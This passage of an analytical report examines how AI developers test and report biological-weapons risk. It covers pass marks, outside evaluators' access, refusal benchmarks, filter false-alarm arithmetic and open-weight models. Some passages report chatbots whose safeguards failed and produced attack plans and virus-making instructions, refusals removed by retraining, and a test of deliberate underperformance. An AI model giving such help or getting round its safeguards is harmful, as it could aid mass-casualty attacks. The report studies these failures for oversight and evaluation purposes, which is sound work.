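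Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for Gemini's score on the virology test. But it compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When the graders added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing Gemini with experts gives a very different impression from showing only that it improved on earlier models.

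OpenAI included expert scores and explained clearly how it had made its protocol questions harder. For the virology test, it used a version with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work. On SecureBio's harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden real progress. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, but OpenAI could still have warned that models might be reaching the limit of the easier one.

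Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. It also reported scores on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without publishing any of the questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the set tests recall of facts or the ability to plan, which matters for judging uplift.

None of the three companies printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or said concretely what evidence would have reversed its conclusion. Three companies is a small sample, and the graders applied their own standard to reports that predate it, but they sent the companies the grades for comment before publishing. The graders chose companies that were already unusually open, since some others had published too little to grade.

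### Pass marks in the companies' policies

If a system card doesn't give a pass mark, the policy that defines the company's thresholds might. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these policies for the organisation SaferAI in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

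The ratings suggest that the policies rarely provide the missing threshold. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for danger, and they typically used wording such as "meaningful uplift" instead. No company stated what probability of a given amount of harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither says how likely such an event would have to be before it withheld a model. If a company had said that it would accept a yearly risk of 0.5%, for instance, outsiders could compare that figure with risk estimates such as Righetti's.

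xAI did better on explaining how harm might come about. It set out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues called the leading practice in the industry. With such a list, a reader can see which steps a developer has tested and which it has not.

The ratings cover written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague policy would score badly. They also predate the current version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

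### Checking the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, can help show whether reporting has improved since spring 2025. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but says the model has not reached Critical. It based these two judgements on the following tests.

| Level | Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
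|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| High | Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| High | Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| High | TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | – |
| Critical | Predicting how changes to a human protein affect it | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
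| Critical | Predicting which animals' cells a virus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Critical | Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

OpenAI ran the last three tests on two versions of Astra, one of which it had not trained to refuse. The table gives the better score for each test.

The grades below are this report's own assessment of the card's biology section against five of STREAM's criteria, and another reader might grade some of them differently.

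| STREAM criterion | Tests for High | Tests for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that would rule danger in or out | Partly met: a mark for every test, but not when OpenAI set it | Partly met: the same, and OpenAI calls the marks preliminary |
| Example question and answer | Not met | Not met |
| Margin of error and number of runs | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Performance of experts or another baseline | Partly met: expert scores for all four, but little on recruitment | Partly met for two tests, not met for two |
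| Evidence that would reverse the conclusion | Partly met: laboratory trials might, but OpenAI names no result | Not met: no rule for combining the tests |

The Astra report clearly improves on the o3 report by showing which results led OpenAI to treat the model as High. Astra exceeded two of the four marks, or three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether two would have been enough.

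OpenAI does not report the number of runs, which makes some scores hard to interpret. On 108 questions, 41.36% comes to 44.67 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or awarded partial credit. The margin of error matters most for the tacit knowledge test. With only 60 questions, a score of 90% has a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%, so even the adjusted score barely clears the 80% mark. In the same card, OpenAI does report the number of questions, the attempts at each and the intervals for a test of whether Astra can deliberately underperform.

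The timing of the pass marks matters because OpenAI has changed them. It is retiring the test in which the model picks out the one protein in five that binds to a target. OpenAI says it used a pass mark of 30% in the past, but it proposed 50% in an earlier card for a test of the same design. The change made no difference here, because Astra scored 0%. That score is odd because it is worse than guessing, although the model was not told that exactly one protein would bind. OpenAI does not explain the result.

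The evidence for the Critical verdict has a larger gap. All four of the current tests measure how well the model predicts biological measurements that scientists have already made. OpenAI believes that the obstacles to a new weapon include coming up with ideas as well as design, but none of the tests measures whether a model can come up with ideas, or whether it could carry out the whole engineering process without human help, which would also count as Critical.

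Astra's poor predictions could still justify the verdict if nobody could reach the Critical threshold without good predictions. OpenAI makes part of this argument for the human protein. It says the task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does poorly at it may have limited ability of the kind Critical describes. But an expert might get predictions from specialised tools and use Astra for ideas and planning, and OpenAI does not explain why that would not meet the Critical threshold.

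SecureBio tested Astra before its release and found that two pre-release versions were the first models it had tested that could generate "designable" proteins within the task's limits on time and computing. OpenAI summarises this finding in the card but bases its conclusion about Critical on its own four tests. It does not say how much weight it gave SecureBio's result.

### Secrecy and tiered reporting

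Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A sample question could contain hazardous information, and a full account of elicitation could show attackers how to get round refusals. Publishing questions also allows later models to learn the answers in training. But developers withhold information for other reasons too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of an internal document about the safeguards on Opus 4. Anthropic removed not only information that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and preliminary analyses.

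Security does not justify leaving out sample sizes, margins of error or the date a company chose a pass mark. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 60 questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published pass marks, so they evidently don't consider them too dangerous to publish. Developers also publish high scores, even though these might attract attackers to a model.

Developers can often publish sample questions too, if they black out the sensitive words. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented question that hides the pathogen and protocol steps but still shows how long and detailed an answer must be. OpenAI redacted a real question the same way for its 2024 trial. Publishing a single question also does little to help later models memorise a test.

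For details that really are sensitive, STREAM recommends a form of tiered reporting in which the company shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publicly confirms what it has seen. Anthropic has allowed something similar for a review of risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

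Anthropic has not disclosed a comparable check of its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1's biological risk. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that the company gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to study other risks, such as autonomy. The reviewers found it "highly concerning" that nobody outside the company had verified the claim about CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

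Anthropic has also tried using its own model as a reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model finished in 24 minutes, and its review opened with a note about its conflict of interest. This may be a quick way to catch mistakes, but readers who doubt the company have little reason to trust its model.

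### Thresholds conceded and thresholds denied

A developer can also reply that proof of safety matters less once it treats a model as dangerous. This is a good reply for OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI applies that level's safeguards to Astra whether or not the model could really guide a novice. If the tests overstate the danger, the safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users unnecessarily. Better reporting would be useful for research, but it would not change the decision to apply the safeguards, and the pressing question is whether they work.

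The reply does not apply to the Critical level, because OpenAI says that Astra has not reached it and uses the test results to justify not applying the extra safeguards it would require. If that conclusion is wrong, the model has less protection than OpenAI's own policy calls for. Readers most need to follow the reasoning here, but OpenAI reports less about the Critical tests than about the High ones.

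Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capabilities described in its CB-1 threshold, which concern known weapons, so it no longer needs to prove that the model lacks them. For the CB-2 threshold, it still relies on evidence that the model falls short. Reviewers noted that this judgement depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

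The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model could use up to a million tokens (the units in which models process text), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that a scientist's time costs $150 to $250 an hour, so the people's work cost 6 to 15 times as much as the model's tokens. Anthropic could show whether a larger token allowance would have raised the model's score, though equal spending isn't necessarily the right standard.

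Despite these objections, the reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. A conclusion can be correct even when the published case for it is weak, but a developer may then use that conclusion to support its next one. In July 2026, Anthropic justified its safeguards for Claude Opus 5 by judging that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic was not fully certain of its judgement of Mythos 5, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

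## Independence: outside testers and their access

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 and did not disclose any outside check of that conclusion. Outsiders have tested the biological abilities of other models, but a tester can be independent of the developer in some respects and not in others. Independence depends on who designs a test, who runs it, who pays for it, who may publish the results and who can stop a release.

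The table applies these questions to a developer's own staff, an expert group such as SecureBio, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both government bodies test models by voluntary agreement with developers.

| Question | Developer's own team | SecureBio, by agreement with the developer | CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
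| Who designs the test? | The developer, partly using outsiders' benchmarks | SecureBio | The institutes, with help from other agencies |
| Who runs it? | The developer | SecureBio, on versions and dates the developer offers | The institutes, on versions the developer offers |
| Who pays? | The developer | OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline | Taxpayers |
| Who may publish? | The developer | SecureBio, with the developer's approval | The institutes and the developer |
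| Who can stop a release? | The company's leaders | The company's leaders | The company's leaders |

Outside testers have the most freedom in designing tests. They have less in running them, because only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model. They have no say in whether the model is released. A developer's staff may also run an outsider's test themselves, as often happens with SecureBio's virology test. The company then decides which version of the model to test and which tools it can use.

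An independent test can still be inaccurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. This problem affects outsiders' tests as much as companies' own.

### The conflict of interest

If testing shows that a model is dangerous, its developer may have to build filters, turn away legitimate customers, improve its security or delay a release while competitors go ahead. The same developer usually chooses the test, sets the schedule and words the conclusion. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

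A company's conflict of interest can bias results even if everyone is honest. Suppose there are three defensible ways to test a borderline model, and each has an independent 50% chance of making it look dangerous. A company that commits to one of them in advance will get a reassuring result half the time. If it runs all three and then finds reasons to rely on the most favourable, it will get a reassuring result 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The staff may sincerely believe they relied on the best test.

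Developers have nevertheless reached conclusions that put them at a disadvantage, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI extended its High safeguards for biology to an Instant model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts very aggressive biology filtering and the delay of Mythos among his company's sacrifices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei lists hurt the company, but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

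Developers have also published embarrassing information that outsiders could hardly have found. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Some tests would also be impractical without the developer's help. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outside groups have the infrastructure for this, so the company asked assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the retraining in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

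This is good evidence that developers do not simply hide danger, though it says less about close calls such as CB-2.

### Time, access and permission to publish

SecureBio had about a week to test GPT-5.5 before its release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. Rising computing costs also limit what they can attempt.

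Axios was writing mostly about cybersecurity, but biology testers need time too. Reflection's 30 attempts at a single ABC-Bench task, DNA design, could have taken up to 75 hours, nearly half a week, if run one after another. Testers can continue after a release, as SecureBio did when it checked GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards, but by then customers are already using the model.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI says it reviews their publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. One excerpt requires written approval before any publication. Another lets researchers publish without approval only if their results come from a publicly available version of a model. This exception is of limited use in biology, because the most informative version to test is often one that OpenAI has not trained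 to refuse, and OpenAI does not release such versions.

METR (2026) described the terms of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not cover biology. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

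Testers do publish criticism under such arrangements. In a May 2026 review that drew on non-public material from Anthropic, METR (2026) wrote that the company's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 described weaknesses in the model's refusals. But readers can't know how many criticisms testers have toned down or left out.

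OpenAI pays testers in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. But testers who want access to the next model still have a reason to be tactful. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI is also trying to influence emerging standards for outside evaluations. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company recommends how to design such evaluations.

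### What CAISI and UK AISI do in biology

The government institutes need developers' cooperation, though not their money. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, CAISI's role under the US government's 2025 plan for AI is to lead evaluations of the most capable models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in biology. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and carries out unclassified evaluations under them.

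Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants CAISI to concentrate on AI abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Developers already run many biological tests, and she argues that doing the same would be hard for CAISI to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers. Her plan would make good use of a small staff, but it would leave testing for weapons that don't spread from person to person largely to the developers.

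OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) early access to o3 to test the model's biological and cyber abilities. UK AISI also had early access, for tests that included cyber and chemical abilities. OpenAI said it includes outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to the company. Its GPT-5.5 card has separate sections on biological evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI.

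The institutes also publish some results themselves. In late 2024 they released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both reports covered biology. Readers can check a developer's summary against such a report, but the developer still decides whether the institutes can test its next model.

### Secrets, specialists and export rules

Secrecy is a bigger problem in biology than in most other areas of AI testing. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would remove a real obstacle, a tester needs to know what has held back weapons programmes, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A private group may therefore test the wrong skill. Government testers may know which skills matter but be unable to tell the public why a result worries them.

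Few people understand both AI evaluation and biological weapons. Hopkins urges government agencies to hire people with both kinds of expertise, since generalists would be less suited to the work. Because of this shortage, the same groups also do several jobs. SecureBio helped develop some of the automated tests in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, according to hugobowne in *SecureBio*. It also tests OpenAI's models and has begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. If those reports rely on tests it helped design, SecureBio will be partly reviewing its own work.

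American export rules can further shrink the pool of specialists, since many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. For example, if an American tester in Washington sends results containing such information to a British colleague in California, that is legally an export to Britain.

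Two sets of rules can apply. The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, such as a company's proprietary knowledge of how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. Americans need no licence to share some of this information with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls information about biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and requires authorisation to share it with almost any foreigner, including nationals of close allies.

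Neither set of rules covers information that is already public. But confidential test results do not usually qualify for that exemption, and a model trained only on public data may combine facts into something new that the rules do control.

A first licence can take a month or more, several times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5. Both departments can also grant multi-year permission for named people and specified information. That may suit an established team, but it doesn't help a developer that needs to consult a new specialist the same week.

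Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any test that the rules prevented, so the size of the problem is uncertain. OpenAI complained about the rules to the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption for approved organisations, which might have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and work only with people from low-risk countries.

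They also want the government to confirm that such testing does not break a separate ban on helping to develop biological weapons. They think it clearly should not, but worry that researchers may hold back without official guidance.

The export rules may also encourage testing, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled information to a foreign user.

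### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. These evaluators could examine a model during training and talk to the people building it. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that mentions outside auditors.

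Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that in October Anthropic's criteria for independence ruled out evaluators that hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Accenture does not appear to meet the funding condition.

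METR's arrangement is much closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require narrow redactions, but METR could publicly object to them.

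Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators and has put METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. METR has since published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on misaligned behaviour and automated research.

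Anthropic includes biology in its outside testing, but on its most restrictive terms. It could give up the right to approve SecureBio's conclusions and still redact hazardous details, as it can with METR.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will mainly study whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes each group's assignment, and none concerns biology. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them far less access than an employee has. The projects are short (Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks), and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to.

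Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them attributed their dismissals to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

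None of the reported terms at either company allows an evaluator to delay a release. METR could publish a warning about Anthropic, which might put public pressure on the company. SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval before publishing a warning about biological weapons.

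## Safeguards and open-weight models once the danger is conceded

As long as a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, testers mainly need to find out what the model can do. Once the developer treats the model as able to give dangerous help, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do at their lower thresholds, another high score on a virology test changes little. To justify releasing the model, the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

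Evaluators switch off refusals and filters when they measure a model's capability, but to test safeguards they leave them on and try to get dangerous help anyway. One success proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a week of failed attempts may only mean that the testers weren't inventive enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

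### Layers of protection

At the deepest layer, a developer can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes limiting a model's knowledge in this way as common for language models. It does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because measuring how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack is still a research problem.

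Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Automatic filters, or classifiers, are separate and usually smaller AI models that flag risky requests and answers. They don't depend on the main model refusing, and a developer can retrain them without changing the main model.

Developers monitor accounts to catch what they can't see in a single conversation. Some of the scientists Anthropic cut off in 2026 had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report general ways of defeating its filters, and hires contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of such methods. Developers let some biologists use a less restricted model after checking who they are.

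### Measuring both errors

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a legitimate one. A model that refused every question about biology would let no harmful ones through, so a model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little unless we also know how often it refuses legitimate ones.

Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio built the BioTIER benchmark to measure both. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, many of which concern harmless topics close to dangerous ones. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, and three other AI models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. The table gives some of the results from the main run.

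| Model | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86% to 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98% or more |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98% or more |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through about 14 of the 398 harmful requests and refused about 34 of the 144 legitimate ones. The legitimate requests it refused were mostly close to the line between legitimate and harmful, so a student with an ordinary biology question would be refused far less often than these figures suggest.

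The results also went out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, only Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same as before. GPT-5.5's score on harmful requests had fallen from 67% to 52%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 46% to 74%, and Gemini still answered nearly all the legitimate requests. Its improvement came with a shift to blocking requests outside the model. A developer can evidently tighten its safeguards without making its model much less useful. Safeguards can also be loosened within weeks of the developer publishing a reassuring figure.

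BioTIER has large gaps. It does not test deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, long conversations or languages other than English. It also scores a wrong answer to a harmful request the same as a right one. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a limit on what information a user could get, and do not claim it measures uplift.

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, examines which safeguard is responsible for blocking risky requests. The study sent questions to models through their developers' services, where the developer might already refuse, and then applied extra filters to the responses. Mahato measures selectivity by subtracting the percentage of legitimate requests blocked from the percentage of risky ones blocked. A safeguard that blocks 80% of risky requests and 30% of legitimate ones scores 50 points, the same as one that blocks 50% of risky requests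 and no legitimate ones. Mahato therefore also limits the share of legitimate requests blocked to 20%.

In the first forward-looking test, two of six combinations of model and filter met the conditions. Both used Claude Opus, whose refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 points. One filter lowered this by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, so an evaluator who looked only at the final result would have wrongly credited the filters. On 104 new pairs of questions, both combinations still blocked more risky requests than legitimate ones, but neither met the 20% limit.

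Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results and does not claim a reduction in biological risk. Measuring the effect on people would require a trial comparing people with only the internet, people with a safeguarded model, and people with the same model without safeguards. If their success rates were 1%, 2% and 6%, respectively, the unprotected model would provide five percentage points of uplift, and the safeguards would remove four of them. The Active Site trial had no group with safeguarded models, since everyone with AI used models with the filters off.

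### The New York Times investigation

A New York Times investigation of 29 April 2026, republished by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), gives some idea of what a model can produce when its safeguards fail. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot before its release for an AI company that a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming. He said that it laid out an attack with a dangerous pathogen, including points he had not thought to ask about. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company later added protections, but he thought them insufficient.

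Other scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of more than a dozen conversations, some with models that anyone could use. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. By this account, Esvelt obtained the chatbot's instructions for the test tubes shown at the White House in 2023, and a colleague took the tubes there.

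Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, and that its own biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini transcripts was public and harmless. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act, and said that the company already accepted some needless refusals for the sake of caution.

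One scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone considerably. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, comparing the job to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he worried about experienced people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice might help skilled biologists, whose main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon.

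Each transcript is good evidence that safeguards failed, but the experts chose which ones to share, so the collection gives little evidence of how often this happens. Like the demonstrations of 2023, the transcripts also lack a comparison with what people could have found without AI. Relman was testing an unreleased product, which is when a company would hope to discover such a failure.

### Ten malicious requests in a million

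Esvelt wants companies to block a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. The rarer malicious requests are, the larger the share of blocked requests that will be legitimate.

Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, of which ten are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about ten malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. The table shows how the reviewers' workload changes with the false alarm rate, assuming the filter still catches 99% of malicious requests and a person spends five minutes on each flag. All these figures are invented.

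| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Share of flags that are malicious | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 830 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 110 | 1 in 11 | 9 hours |

At 1%, one reviewer would need about 21 working weeks to get through the flags. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judged 95% of cases correctly, they would wrongly condemn about 500 legitimate requests, or roughly 50 for every malicious one they identified. A company that banned people on the strength of a single flag and a quick review would mostly be banning innocent users. (It would also be reading a great deal of scientists' unpublished work.)

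Broadening the filter has sharply diminishing returns. Suppose the company raised the catch rate from 99% to 99.9%, and this doubled false alarms to 2%. For every 11 million requests, the filter would catch one more malicious request and flag about 110,000 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if the extra malicious request might lead to a pandemic. But most malicious requests come from people who would fail anyway, and some of the blocked researchers may be working on vaccines.

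Anthropic made roughly this trade with Fable 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company explains that a very broad biology filter let it release the model while it kept refining the safeguards. It then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. The narrower version still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

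Reviewing all of an account's requests together makes attackers easier to identify. Someone who sends 50 malicious requests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if its errors are independent, but will also set off about 49 alarms. A typical student sending 50 legitimate requests will usually set off none or one. The number of alarms easily distinguishes the attacker from the student, but it is much less useful for distinguishing the attacker from a virologist, whose everyday questions may set off the filter repeatedly.

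### Vetted access for biologists

A company needs information from outside the conversation to tell a virologist from an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program offers selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with weapons.

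Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The institution must have controls against misuse by its staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, with similar checks. It launched the model only for business customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

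Like their predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. A single assessment of the model is therefore not enough. GovAI recommends that developers assess the safeguards separately for each way they offer a model, publish the rate of false alarms, and add oversight wherever they relax restrictions.

Vetting is far better at establishing people's identity than their intentions. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may impersonate them, and oversight standards vary between institutions. The misuse cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved working scientists, some of whom might have passed a check on their qualifications. Strict vetting would also be hardest for honest researchers at small or little-known institutions, who have the most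 trouble documenting their oversight.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these protections depend on the developer running the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies without the developer's filters. The developer can't vet these users, see what they do with their copies, or close their accounts. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can't recall the copies.

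Removing dangerous material from the training data is the main safeguard that remains once a model's weights are released. Even this may not last, since people can retrain the model or connect it to other sources and tools. The figures for open-weight models in the BioTIER table are for the models as released, before anyone had tried to weaken their safeguards. Even so, the best of them answered more than half of the harmful requests.

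In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, it found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI thinks four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models.

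The index measures general ability, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. There is no equivalent estimate for biology. The gap may be small on written virology questions, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly on different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

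The protection that safeguards provide can be short-lived. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards in May 2025. In July, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4. The margins of error overlap and the index doesn't test biology specifically, but a comparable model was probably available to download within about two months. In BioTIER, the Qwen model of the time refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

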